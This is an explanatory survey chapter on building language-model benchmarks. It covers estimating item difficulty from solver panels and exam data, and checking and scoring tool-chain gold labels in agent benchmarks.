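Sun and colleagues used twelve solvers for most benchmarks, from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 397 billion. They divided a public leaderboard into ten bands, picked one model at random from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. This spread matters because twelve equally strong models would pass or fail many of the same items, making it hard to tell how those items differ.

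To test whether twelve solvers were enough, they removed one at a time and re-estimated the difficulties. The rank correlation with the original estimates averaged 0.99 and never fell below 0.909. The test is fairly lenient because each new set of estimates shares eleven solvers with the original. Twelve well-spread models are probably enough to rank items by difficulty. Many more are needed to find faulty items or to estimate how sharply each item separates strong solvers from weak ones.

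Running twelve solvers can still take a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues ran each solver eight times per problem on a 500-problem mathematics test, for a total of 48,000 answers. Keppler and colleagues only needed to remove easy questions, so they used a method that takes less computation. They dropped any question that at least two of three small models answered correctly, which removed 217 of 437 certification questions.

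After this filtering, the strongest models' scores fell only a little, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell by 25 percentage points. Questions that are hard for small models may therefore be easy for large ones. Ministral 3B's score fell from 62% to 18%, but it was one of the three models used in the filter, so much of its drop was a result of the selection itself. A model used to choose the hard items shouldn't appear in the final comparison.

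Measured difficulty can also guide the writing of new items. BenchFill, a program by Sun and colleagues, adds items at difficulty levels that a benchmark lacks. To get an item at 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, it might prompt the model MiniMax-M2.7 with items measured at 0.48, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.62 and ask for variants. Solvers attempt each variant, and GPT-5.4 checks its answer. The variants closest to the target difficulty then serve as examples for the next round.

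After up to eight rounds of 16 variants, the selected items were on average 0.005 from their targets, compared with 0.048 for a simpler search with the same budget. The true distances are probably somewhat larger, because every estimate contains some error and the program picks the variant whose estimate is closest. Human experts also reviewed the selected items, which is important because a wrong gold answer could help an item reach a high target. BenchFill succeeds because it measures many attempts and keeps the best, so its results don't show that a model can write to a requested difficulty on its first try.

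### Why the estimates age

An accurate difficulty estimate can stop being useful as solvers improve. If two items have difficulties 0 and 2, a solver with ability 1 passes them 73% and 27% of the time. A solver with ability 6 passes them 99.8% and 98.2% of the time, so both are practically easy. Keppler and colleagues found this on two older cybersecurity tests, where even smaller models scored close to 100% on both the easy and the medium questions.

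The items' order of difficulty can also change. The one-parameter model assumes that a single scale of ability describes every solver, but a new language model may be much better at arithmetic and no better at reading ambiguous clauses. Calculations would then rank lower in difficulty and ambiguous questions higher. Items can also become easier because their answers have entered the training data.

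A difficulty estimate should therefore come with the names of the solvers, the date and the number of attempts. When new models appear, a developer can run them on the old items, estimate their abilities and check whether the items keep the same order of difficulty. *The Tell-Tale Trace* chooses levels separately for each model, where that model succeeds between 30% and 90% of the time, instead of using a universal "hard" label. None of the levels it tested was hard enough to bring Qwen3 14B into that range.

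## Can a model tell what people will find hard?

Difficulty labels often describe what people, rather than models, would find hard. BenchMaker's scale from 1 to 10, for example, places a PhD student at level 7, so a label of 7 implies that someone with less training would struggle. Few benchmark developers can check this, because they rarely have hundreds of people take their test.

Exam boards do have such data, because they often try out new questions on real candidates and record how many answer correctly. More than 300 medical students answered each of 667 retired questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), and millions of people take Brazil's national secondary-school exam, ENEM, every year. Exams therefore offer the cleanest test of whether a model can predict how hard people will find a question. Specialists also review the questions, so a wrong gold answer is less likely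 to explain a high failure rate. The main limitation is that people wrote the questions, so most of these studies test whether a model can judge difficulty, not whether it can write a question at a requested level.

### Model ratings and exam results

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a large college admission test, which came with levels of easy, medium and hard. They kept 217 questions for the final comparison. The published percentages imply these counts for GPT-4.1 at its lowest randomness setting:

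| Actual level | Rated easy | Rated medium | Rated hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (77) | 42 | 34 | 1 |
| Medium (75) | 5 | 64 | 6 |
| Hard (65) | 3 | 34 | 28 |

GPT-4.1 chose the right level for 134 questions (61.8%). But accuracy treats rating a hard question as easy as no worse than rating it as medium. Wang and colleagues therefore use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more:

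κ = 1 − (observed weighted errors) / (weighted errors expected by chance)

With three levels, an error of one level counts as 1/4 and an error of two levels counts as 1. GPT-4.1 made 79 errors of one level and four of two levels, for a total of 23.75. If it had used each rating as often as it did, but at random, the expected total would be about 56.3. Kappa is therefore 1 − 23.75/56.3, or 0.578, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

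This was the best result among many combinations of models and prompts, so it is probably somewhat too high. At the default randomness setting, GPT-4.1's kappa was 0.447. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that Wang and colleagues trained on other questions from the same test, reached 0.625.

The newer GPT-5.4 did much worse, with a kappa of 0.197. It rated 180 of the 217 questions as easy, including 37 of the 65 hard ones, and rated only three of the hard ones as hard. GPT-5's kappa also fell with more reasoning, from 0.410 at the minimal level to 0.198 at the default level.

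However, kappa falls both when a model puts questions in the wrong order and when it orders them fairly well but rates them all too low. GPT-5's main problem was rating questions too low. At default settings, its rank correlation with the actual levels was 0.457, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.503. GPT-5 never used the "hard" label, but 28 of the 36 questions it rated as medium were hard. A developer who knew this could treat its "medium" as "hard".

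Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, found a similar pattern on 1,031 ENEM questions. They converted the official difficulty estimates, which come from item response theory, to a scale from 1 to 10 and had ten models rate the questions on the same scale. With each model's best prompt, the rank correlation between its ratings and the official difficulty was between 0.31 and 0.37 for seven models and between 0.10 and 0.20 for the other three. These correlations are modest, but the ratings do contain some information about which questions are harder.

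All ten models rated the questions too easy on average. Most models' ratings were about one point too low, but GPT-4o's were 1.8 points too low and those of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 were about three points too low. The lowest typical error (root-mean-square error) of any model was 1.40 points, higher than the 1.19 points that would result from giving every question the average difficulty.

Brant and colleagues corrected the ratings by adding a constant to each model's scores, estimated from questions of known difficulty. This cut o3's error, averaged over prompts, from 3.53 to 1.80. Adding a constant can't change the order of the questions, and it leaves the ratings too spread out for how weakly they predict difficulty. Shrinking them towards the average would reduce the error further, but only to slightly less than that of guessing the average difficulty for every question. For a correlation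 of r, the best straight-line correction multiplies the error of that guess by √(1 − r²). With r = 0.37, the error falls from 1.19 to about 1.11. Even well-calibrated ratings would therefore be a poor guide to the exact difficulty of any one question.

The models were at some disadvantage on this exam. About 38% of the questions contained images, which the models received as text descriptions, and all the questions had been machine-translated into English.

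Models can also avoid the extremes of the difficulty scale. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension* (Jain, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) compared difficulty estimates by GPT-4o and o1 with the results of 2,142 learners on about 1,000 reading questions. Both models' estimates clustered towards the middle, especially o1's, even though the prompts included data on how students had performed. Because the models had that data, the study can't show how well they would estimate the difficulty of a new question.

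### Why stronger models underrate difficulty

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (December 2025) compared 21 models on four sets of exam questions. They gave each model the question and its correct answer and asked for a difficulty rating. The average rank correlation with human difficulty was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medical questions to 0.41 for mathematics from the SAT, a US college admission test. GPT-4.1 had the highest average at 0.44, while GPT-5 had 0.34.

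One of the four sets contains 1,338 SAT reading and writing questions. These are probably the ones Wang and colleagues used, minus those that need a figure. Several researchers worked on both studies. The two results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are therefore not independent.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor ratings to a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that finds a question trivial has trouble recognising why a student would not. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. Most medical students may not know an obscure fact about a drug, but a model that has memorised it has no sign that a question about it is harder than others.

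Telling a model to act as a weak student barely changes what it can solve. With this instruction, GPT-5's accuracy on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, while GPT-4.1's accuracy on SAT reading and writing rose from 88.8% to 91.5%.

The instruction can still improve ratings. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to rate questions as a weak student, its kappa rose from 0.136 to 0.433 on the 1,338 questions, partly because it stopped rating nearly every question as easy. The same role slightly lowered GPT-4o's kappa. Li and colleagues averaged each model's ratings from four prompts, one with no role and one each for a weak, average and strong student. This raised GPT-5's average correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. They think the gain comes from averaging out noise rather than from realistic role-play. Averaging four ratings from a single prompt would be a simple test of this.

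A newer model is not necessarily worse at ranking questions by difficulty. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on questions from the USMLE and from the US certification exam for physician assistants. Its rank correlations were 0.443 on 201 questions and 0.488 on 158. GPT-5 scored 0.36 on the full USMLE set, but with samples this small the difference could be due to chance. By the conversion used earlier for β, a correlation of 0.488 means that about 44% of the questions the model rates in the hardest fifth belong there.

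Xiong and colleagues also found a better way to ask. They showed smaller open models two questions at a time and asked which would be harder for the exam's candidates. Every question appeared in at least 40 pairs, and the models judged each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever question comes first. A statistical model then gave every question a score s, chosen to fit this formula as well as possible:

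P(question i is judged harder than question j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with a second question in place of the solver. For Gemma 4 31B, the best of the six judges, comparing pairs instead of rating single questions raised the correlation from 0.349 to 0.424 on the USMLE training questions and from 0.411 to 0.439 on the other exam. This may be because a model can compare two questions without knowing how able the candidates are.

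The full procedure took 27,040 judgments for 667 questions, but most judges reached about 95% of the full procedure's correlation with 10 to 15 comparisons per question. Gemma's comparisons matched Claude's results when combined with simple features of the questions and signals from other open models. An exam board can run these models on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send secret questions to an outside company.

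### Simulated classrooms

Instead of asking a model how hard a question is, a developer can have it play many pupils and count their mistakes. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, tried this with 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government test with published results for a national sample of pupils. The method has five steps:

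1. The researchers create a class of 300 imaginary pupils in grade 4, 8 or 12. Of these, 75 are below the basic level, 105 are basic, 75 are proficient and 45 are advanced.
2. A prompt tells the model which pupil to play and describes what pupils at that level can do. In some versions it also gives the pupil a name.
3. The model answers every question once for each pupil.
4. A program marks the answers and calculates the share of the class that got each question right.
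5. Item response theory, fitted to the marks, estimates the ability of each group and the difficulty of each question.

The class's success rates from step 4 correlated most strongly with real pupils' national results when Acquaye and colleagues combined three Gemma models. The correlations were 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. They tested the difficulty estimates from step 5 separately, using pairs of questions in which real pupils had found one easy and the other hard. The Gemma models' estimates put the two questions in the right order 77% to 90% of the time.

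The combination used models selected for doing well on the same questions, so its results are somewhat optimistic. Averaging all ten models, which avoids this selection, gave correlations of 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74. With a correlation of 0.82, about two-thirds of the questions predicted to be in the hardest fifth would belong there, compared with less than half for the direct ratings on the medical exams.

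When Acquaye and colleagues asked the models directly what percentage of pupils would succeed, the correlations were close to zero (0.01 to 0.15 for GPT-4o). But Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 for GPT-4o's direct ratings of SAT mathematics questions. They used different questions and a different prompt, and they gave the models the correct answer. Simulation's advantage over a good direct prompt may therefore be smaller than the NAEP comparison suggests.

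Giving the pupils names from several ethnic groups also helped. In classes of 50 simulated by Gemma 2 9B, the correlations rose from 0.62, 0.57 and 0.67 without names to 0.72, 0.66 and 0.74 with them. Acquaye and colleagues don't know whether the names made the prompts more varied or led the model to answer according to stereotypes.

The models that predicted best were relatively weak at mathematics. Gemma 2 27B solved 74% of the questions when it answered normally, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 92% but simulated pupils poorly. The method works only if the model makes mistakes. Suppose 80% of real pupils solve one question and 40% solve another. If a strong model's imaginary pupils solve them 99% and 98% of the time, the gap is one percentage point, about the size of the chance variation in a class of 300. A weaker model might produce rates of 85% and 55%, which would make the order clear.

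A weak model also has to find the same questions hard as pupils do. Llama 3 8B solved 81% of the questions, slightly fewer than Gemma 3 27B, but its correlations were only 0.42 to 0.44, while the Gemma model's were above 0.70. Even the better models often failed for different reasons than pupils did. The most common wrong answer in the simulated class matched that of real pupils on only about 31% to 47% of questions, compared with the 20% to 25% that random choice would give.

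More specific instructions can help a strong model make the kinds of mistakes pupils make. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a test of 15 fraction problems that 536 pupils had taken. It described each simulated pupil by which of five skills the pupil had, such as simplifying fractions or borrowing from a whole number. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning switched on, the rank correlation between simulated and real difficulty rose from 0.24 without these profiles to 0.86 with random ones. With reasoning switched off, it rose from 0.00 to 0.54. Reasoning probably helps the model work out which steps a pupil without a given skill would get wrong.

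Making each profile as common as it was among the real pupils raised the figure from 0.86 to 0.90, but this used the pupils' answers, which a developer wouldn't have for a new test. The number of skills a problem needs may also explain much of the result. If each imaginary pupil has an independent 50% chance of having each skill, on average half the class lacks the skill for a one-skill problem, and seven-eighths lack at least one skill for a three-skill problem. The evidence comes from only 15 problems in a single, widely studied test, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on reading or medicine, where it is harder to list the skills a question needs.

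### Programming problems and questions that models wrote

In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) had GPT-4o rate 1,825 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise, as Easy, Medium or Hard. Its ratings matched the site's labels 37.75% of the time. Of the 385 problems that LeetCode labels Hard, GPT-4o rated 321 Easy, 43 Medium and 21 Hard.

The paper compared GPT-4o with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, after training it on other LeetCode problems. LightGBM was 86% accurate, but the comparison isn't fair because LightGBM was given each problem's acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that pass. That rate almost directly measures how often people fail, and a newly written problem doesn't have one.

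LightGBM also received numeric limits, such as the largest input a solution must handle, which Tabib and Deedar removed or obscured for GPT-4o. These limits can determine how hard a problem is. Comparing every pair in a list of 1,000 numbers takes about half a million comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. A list of a million numbers takes about half a trillion, so the programmer needs a faster method. Without the limits, GPT-4o may have been right that a simple program would solve some of the Hard problems.

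GPT-4o's result is still poor. Since 1,440 of the problems are Easy or Medium, always guessing the more common of those two labels would have been right at least 39.5% of the time. But the labels are LeetCode's own, and Tabib and Deedar didn't check them against a group of programmers, so the study is only indirect evidence about what programmers find hard.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o wrote 385 new problems, with instructions to make them Hard and to include large inputs and tight limits. When it rated them later, it called 384 Medium and one Hard. Nobody had people solve the problems, so we don't know whether GPT-4o failed to write Hard problems or underrated the ones it wrote. The new problems also came from only 21 existing titles, so many may resemble each other.

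*Atom Learning Model (ALM)* (Bogdan, 2026) describes a trial in two English secondary schools in which a model wrote mathematics questions for 373 children over seven weeks and labelled each question's difficulty. Across 730 questions, the rank correlation between the difficulty label and the share of correct answers was −0.0123, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Part of the reason may be that the system chose questions to suit each child. If strong pupils get hard questions and weaker pupils get easy ones, both groups might answer 70% correctly even if the labels are accurate. Bogdan concludes that a language model can't tell how hard a question is by looking at it. The exam studies contradict this as a general claim, but the trial gives no reason to trust a difficulty label taken directly from the model that wrote the question.

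### Sorting questions before a pilot

A correlation of 0.45, roughly what Claude Opus 5 achieved on the medical exams, is useful for deciding which questions to try on people first. Suppose a developer has 200 candidate questions, can test only 80, and wants those to include as many as possible of the 40 that people will find hardest. If ratings and difficulty both follow a bell curve, the 80 questions that the model rates hardest will include about 27 of those 40, compared with an average of 16 for 80 questions chosen at random. Brant and colleagues recommend this kind of screening, followed by human review and a small pilot.

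The pilot should also include some questions that the model rated easy. Otherwise the developer would not find the 13 or so hard questions that the model did not rate as hard, or learn how far the model's "easy" differs from what people find easy. With results from across the range, the developer can convert the ratings to the human scale, much as Brant and colleagues did with their constant. The developer has to check this conversion again when the model, the type of question or the group of people changes.

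Without such data, ratings can't support claims about absolute levels, such as that a question is "PhD level" or that 60% of pupils will solve it. Naming the intended group in the prompt doesn't replace the data. Brant and colleagues told four models that the students came from one of seven countries, including Finland and the Dominican Republic. The average ratings differed by only about 0.35 points on the ten-point scale, and for three of the four models the differences were not significantly related to the countries' results in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds.

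## How are tool-chain labels made, and are they right?

The tool chain on the Bergen item is "geocode", "rainfall_history", "count". A developer can write the question first and then work out which calls answer it, but the resulting chain may have needless or missing steps. The developer can also choose the calls first and write a question around them, in which case the question may not need the chain or may leave out something the solver has to know.

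### Starting from the question

Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions first for the 107 clinical tasks in *MedCTA*, which are about scans, tissue slides and reports. They took existing questions that require a single look at an image and had a language model turn each one into a task with several steps. The model's drafts tended to reveal the method. One included instructions to find two veins in a CT scan, check each for a clot and then name the type of clot. Annotators shortened this to a question about which type of clot the scan shows, and clinicians checked the finished questions.

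A model then drafted the tool chain, given the question, the list of tools and the answer. Knowing the answer makes drafting easier, but it also lets the model work backwards. For the Bergen item, a model that knows the answer is 4 could propose any plausible calls and assume that they produce it.

Running the chain exposes such guesses. Technical annotators checked the tool, inputs and output at every step, cut steps that were redundant or likely to break, and ran the final version. Clinicians then confirmed that the outputs supported the answer. In one case, the model's draft included a step to draw a box around part of a scan before looking for a blockage in a vein. The diagnosis didn't require the box, and the extra tool call could have made the chain fail.

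This review makes a chain short and sound, but other chains may also be valid. MedCTA stores several answers where clinicians could reasonably differ, but only one chain per task. None of the 18 models completed any task under its strict measure of chain success, yet the best one answered 31.54% of the questions correctly, so those answers must have come from runs that failed the measure. Many runs stopped too early or contained badly formed tool calls, but some may have followed a different valid chain.

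### Starting from the chain

For TaskBench, Shen and colleagues first built graphs that link tools that can be used one after another. In the graph of AI tools for text, images and sound, two tools are linked if one outputs the type of data that the next accepts. A program picks a single tool, a chain of tools or a branching structure from the graph. GPT-4 then writes a request that calls for those tools, and it fills in their inputs.

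The graph doesn't always ensure that a chain makes sense. TaskBench's set of everyday services, such as web search and shopping, has 40 tools and 1,560 links. Since 40 × 39 = 1,560, every tool links to every other, so the graph allows any order. GPT-4 then has to invent a situation in which someone would want the chain's services in that order. Three experts rated its requests somewhat more natural when the prompt included the links as well as the tools (3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.44 without the links).

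Shen and colleagues also used a program to check whether the tools and links in GPT-4's finished chain matched those in the sampled one. This comparison doesn't show whether the request needs those tools, so they used a language model and human reviewers to check that.

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses 250 working tools on 28 servers, connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for describing and calling tools. Its pipeline searches for chains of tools in which one tool's output can serve as another's input, and a language model writes a task around each chain. A model then rewrites the tasks that pass a filter for solvability and realism, leaving out tool names and steps, and people inspect the results.

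Removing the steps makes a task more natural, but it also lets a solver use different tool calls to complete it. One printed task asks for a week of camping that starts and ends in Denver and includes the three closest suitable parks, the weather and the driving directions. A solver could get the driving times from a tool that compares many distances at once, or ask for directions to each park separately. Wang and colleagues therefore use rules to check whether the calls are valid, run without errors and satisfy dependencies, and a judge model to assess whether the solver completed the task.

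Keren and colleagues call their method Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution, or TASTE. A simple statistical model builds sequences of tools, choosing each tool based on the few before it, and a language model labels each sequence plausible or implausible. The labels adjust the statistical model's probabilities for the next round, so it becomes less likely to produce patterns such as modifying a reservation after cancelling it. A program then groups similar sequences among 2,000 candidates and keeps 50 or 114 representative ones, depending on the subject. For each of these, a language model writes a scenario, instructions for a simulated user and the database records that the sequence needs.

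A program runs the gold calls to make sure that they work. Another agent then attempts the task with hints, which consist of the gold calls in shuffled order with some inputs hidden. For the Bergen item, the hints might look like this:

> count(data=????, threshold=20)
> geocode(place="Bergen, Norway")
> rainfall_history(coordinates=????, month="March 2026")

The agent has to work out the order and the missing inputs, so success is evidence that the task can be solved. But here the hints contain the word "Norway", which the question lacks, so the agent could pass the check even though an ordinary solver can't tell which Bergen the question means. Hiding a different set of inputs on each attempt would make the check more likely to catch this omission.

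When a task fails a check, TASTE writes it again, and after repeated failures it switches to another chain from the same group. It later makes the accepted tasks harder by giving the user vaguer instructions and adding misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the user wants. These changes can introduce new ambiguities, so a check on the original task doesn't show that the harder version is valid.

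### Four tests of a chain

Whichever way a developer made the chain, calling it "right" can mean four things.

| Test | On the Bergen item | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chain runs | All three calls return data rather than an error | Run the calls |
| It yields the gold answer | "count" returns 4 | Compare the last output with the gold answer |
| Every step is needed | No solver can get 4 without all three calls | Remove steps, and let solvers try without tools |
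| Other valid chains get credit | A solver that counts the days in Python also passes | Score several correct solutions |

Programs can check whether a tool chain runs and what it returns, but the results apply only to the day of the check. A weather service, for example, might later correct its records or change its input format.

A chain can also return the gold answer and still be wrong. Suppose "geocode" returns the Dutch Bergen when the question means another Bergen. The chain finds four days with more than 20 mm of rain there, and the developer stores 4 as the gold answer. The chain's output then matches the gold answer by definition, so comparing them is informative only if the gold answer came from somewhere else.

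Even for simple items, it is worth comparing the tool's output with the answer if the answer was produced independently. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* prints an example in which the solver must decode "NWTPYE" with a shift of 11 letters. The printed answer is CIPHER, but moving each letter back 11 places gives CLIENT. In another example, the standard deviation of ten numbers should be 6.20 or 6.53, depending on the formula, but the printed answer is 6.33. A solver that called the right tool would be marked wrong on both. These may be errors in the paper rather than the benchmark, since a program generates the tasks and the better models scored above 90% on the single-step ones with tools.

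Removing one call at a time shows which calls the chain needs, but a solver may be able to skip some of them. If "rainfall_history" accepts only coordinates, the chain breaks without "geocode". But many models could supply the coordinates of a well-known city like Bergen (about 60.4° north, 5.3° east) without looking them up. Since nobody can list every possible shortcut, a developer also has to see what actual solvers do.

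### Can solvers manage without the tools?

The most direct way to test whether a task needs tools is to take them all away. Without tools, the six open models in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks but only 15.5% of the hard ones. For a typical model in the group, then, it would be wrong to label most of the easy tasks as requiring a tool.

The hard tasks need tools for different reasons. Some are about things that exist only in the benchmark's own data, such as the year of an invented treaty, so a model can't work out the answer by reasoning. Others are calculations that a model could do without tools if it made no mistakes, such as finding the determinant of a 5×5 matrix. Some can be guessed, such as whether 104,729 is prime, because there are only two possible answers.

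The solvers were Qwen3 and Llama models from 2024 and 2025. Stronger 2026 models can probably do many of the hard calculations without a tool, but they can't give the date of an invented treaty without looking it up. Developers who want their questions to keep requiring a tool should therefore make them depend on information that only the tool provides, rather than on calculations that are too long for current models.

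These percentages come from tasks that program generators deliberately varied in how much they need tools, so they don't show how often model-written chains are unnecessary. A developer can run the same test on a model-written benchmark. If solvers answer the Bergen item correctly 90% of the time with tools and 5% without them, the tools clearly matter, but if they still score 85% without tools, the item mostly tests something else.

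Watching which tools models call is a poor substitute for this test, because they often call tools they don't need. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy single-step tasks, although it could solve about three-quarters of the easy tasks without tools. If a developer records such a run as the gold chain, the label will include calls the solver didn't need.

### Matching the chain or checking the result

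He and colleagues use two measures to compare a solver's calls with the gold chain. Exact match requires the solver to call every gold tool and no others, while inclusion is the share of the gold tools that the solver called. A separate measure covers the inputs. The table shows exact match, inclusion and a simple answer check for five ways of solving the Bergen item, assuming that the gold answer of 4 is right and that "rainfall_history" also accepts place names.

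| What the solver does | Exact match | Inclusion | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the three gold calls | Pass | 100% | Pass |
| Gives "Bergen, Norway" to "rainfall_history", then counts | Fail | 67% | Pass |
| Makes the gold calls and also looks up the wind | Fail | 100% | Pass |
| Makes the gold calls, but for the Dutch Bergen, and gets 6 | Pass | 100% | Fail |
| Guesses 4 without calling a tool | Fail | 0% | Pass |

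Exact matching wrongly rejects a solver that skips "geocode" when the call isn't needed. Matching only the tool names accepts a solver that looks up the wrong city. Inclusion allows more extra calls but still penalises a valid shortcut. Checking the final answer accepts any route that produces it, including a lucky guess.

These measures can give very different results. On the indirectly worded requests in He and colleagues' benchmark, Claude 3.7 called 55.4% of the gold tools on average but matched the whole set on only 13.5% of requests. GPT-5 mini matched the whole set on 15.5% and answered 38.0% correctly, so it answered at least 22.5% correctly with a different set of tools. In those cases, it may have made an unnecessary call, recalled the answer from training or used a valid alternative.

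He and colleagues tried to limit the alternatives by removing duplicate tools, such as a second flight-search service. This makes exact matching fairer but the choice of tools less realistic, because a real catalogue may well contain several services that do the same job.

The number of valid chains can grow quickly. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that solvers can reorder independent steps or use an equivalent tool. Five independent calls can be made in 5! = 120 orders. If the solver can also choose between two equivalent tools for each call, there are 120 × 2⁵ = 3,840 valid chains. A benchmark that stores one chain and accepts only an exact match would reject the other 3,839.

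Kulkarni and colleagues score a sequence of calls on what they can check directly, without comparing it to a stored chain. A sequence earns one point for a readable format, up to three for valid tool names and inputs, one if every call runs, and five for the correct answer. A Qwen3 8B model trained with this score solved 90% of tasks with five or six calls, while one trained to match a reference chain solved none. However, a model rewarded only for the format and the correct answer also solved none, even though that reward never penalises a valid alternative chain. The experiment therefore supports giving more detailed feedback in training, but it can't show how often exact matching marks a good solver wrong.

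Final-state checks are another way to accept different routes, but they suit only tasks that change something. The Bergen item just asks for information, so the database should end up unchanged, and a check of the database alone would pass a solver that did nothing.

Suppose the task is instead to record the number of wet days in a flood log. The check compares the solver's log with the one the gold chain would produce, so the solver can use "geocode", Python or neither. The check may still wrongly reject a solver that enters "4 days" or adds an optional comment. It may also wrongly accept a solver that records the correct number but tells the user a different one.

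### The 2026 audit of four benchmarks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues measured how often such errors happen. They ran Kimi K2.6 on the retail tasks in τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and MiniMax M2.7 on three other benchmarks. Three experts read the full record of each attempt and decided whether the model had done what the user wanted. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of 496 cases (18.5%).

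| Benchmark | How it scores | Verdicts checked | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database and required statements | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the calls and final state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge model checks claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge model | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The experts may also have made mistakes. The review took 89 hours in total, or 10.8 minutes per attempt. If all three experts read every attempt, each spent an average of only 3.6 minutes on it.

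Some disagreements came from faulty reference data. In one task, a user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of the other upcoming flights. (The audit lists this as a retail task, although it is about flights.) The remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It had made all five expected calls and left the database in the correct state. But the benchmark required the answer to contain "1628", a total that included reservations the user was cancelling, so a more flexible scorer couldn't have fixed the problem.

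Other disagreements came from the scoring. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, failed some attempts because of punctuation or a difference in data unrelated to the task. It also stopped some attempts before the agent could correct a mistake. In a subset of 50 multi-turn tasks, 20 of the 25 official failures were mismatches in the final state, though in some of these the agent really had skipped a necessary action.

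It isn't always obvious whether the scoring or the gold chain is at fault. In another τ²-Bench task, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without processing the returns. The agent passed because the unchanged database matched the target. Vaghasiya and colleagues present this as a weakness of final-state scoring, but the underlying fault seems to be in the gold chain. If it had included the returns, the target database would have been different and the agent would have failed.

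Vaghasiya and colleagues don't count how many of the 92 disagreements came from each source, so 18.5% isn't the share of wrong tool chains. The errors can partly cancel out in a model's overall score. In the 11 disagreements on τ²-Bench, the benchmark wrongly recorded eight failures and three passes, which lowered the score by a net 4.5 percentage points.

The audit doesn't identify who wrote each benchmark, so 18.5% isn't an error rate for model-written items either. Kulkarni and colleagues describe BFCL v3, the version before the one in the audit, as generated by language models. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) classifies τ²-Bench as not automatically generated. LiveMCPBench includes solution steps written by people, and the audit gives no information about who wrote MCP-Atlas. BFCL had about twice the disagreement rate of τ²-Bench, but the two also differ in their tasks,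 their scoring and the model that attempted them.

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same 95 tasks and setup. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. That is close to the standard deviation of about 4.7 points expected if every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing on each run. With this much variation, single runs of two identical models would differ by more than 7.6 points about a third of the time.

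Part of the variation comes from the scorer, which doesn't normally use the human-written steps. On every run, a language model writes a new list of key points for each task, and a judge model grades the attempt against that list. The default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the benchmark's paper recommends. But the agent also made a new attempt at every task on every run, so the experiment can't separate the agent's inconsistency from the judge's. To separate them, a developer would have to save one set of attempts and score it many times.

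Vaghasiya and colleagues, who carried out the audit, are also promoting their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. It uses programs to check the outcome of each task and a judge model only for qualities such as clear communication. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%), and the other 19 were all wrongly marked as failures. This is a good result for the method, but the tasks and most of the models were different from those in the audit. Vaghasiya and colleagues say that the figures aren't a controlled ranking of the benchmarks.

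### Storing rules instead of a chain

Another way to credit different routes is to store a set of rules and accept any chain that follows them. Anand and colleagues generate such rules from procedural manuals. In their main example, an employee needs a monitor that the company already has in stock. The agent has to check the inventory before assigning someone to fetch the monitor, and must not create a purchase order.

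GPT-5.4 writes the rules, so they may be wrong. To check them, the same model separately describes the manual's procedure, including what must be true before each call and what the call changes. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, then compares the rules with this description. It first looks for a chain that obeys the rules but violates the described procedure. For example, if the rules don't forbid the purchase order, the solver can find a chain that includes one.

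The solver also looks for rules that are too strict. Suppose one rule for the Bergen item requires the agent to call "count", but the procedure's description also allows the agent to count in Python. The solver can find a chain that counts in Python and breaks only that rule. A language model then decides whether to remove the rule. In their experiments, Anand and colleagues ran up to five rounds of this comparison and repair.

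Of 703 test cases, 297 passed the automatic checks. Anand and colleagues inspected all 297 and removed 12, some because a rule required an exact piece of text. That left 285, or 41% of the original cases. The 406 that didn't pass the automatic checks aren't necessarily wrong, since the system sets aside any case with a conflict it can't resolve.

They found no case in which GPT-5.4 had made the same mistake in both the rules and the description. This is encouraging because the solver can't detect such a mistake, but the only evidence is their own inspection. The solver checked only chains of up to 16 calls. The rules apply only to tool calls, so an agent could obey all of them and still tell the user the wrong thing.

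### Judges that follow the reference

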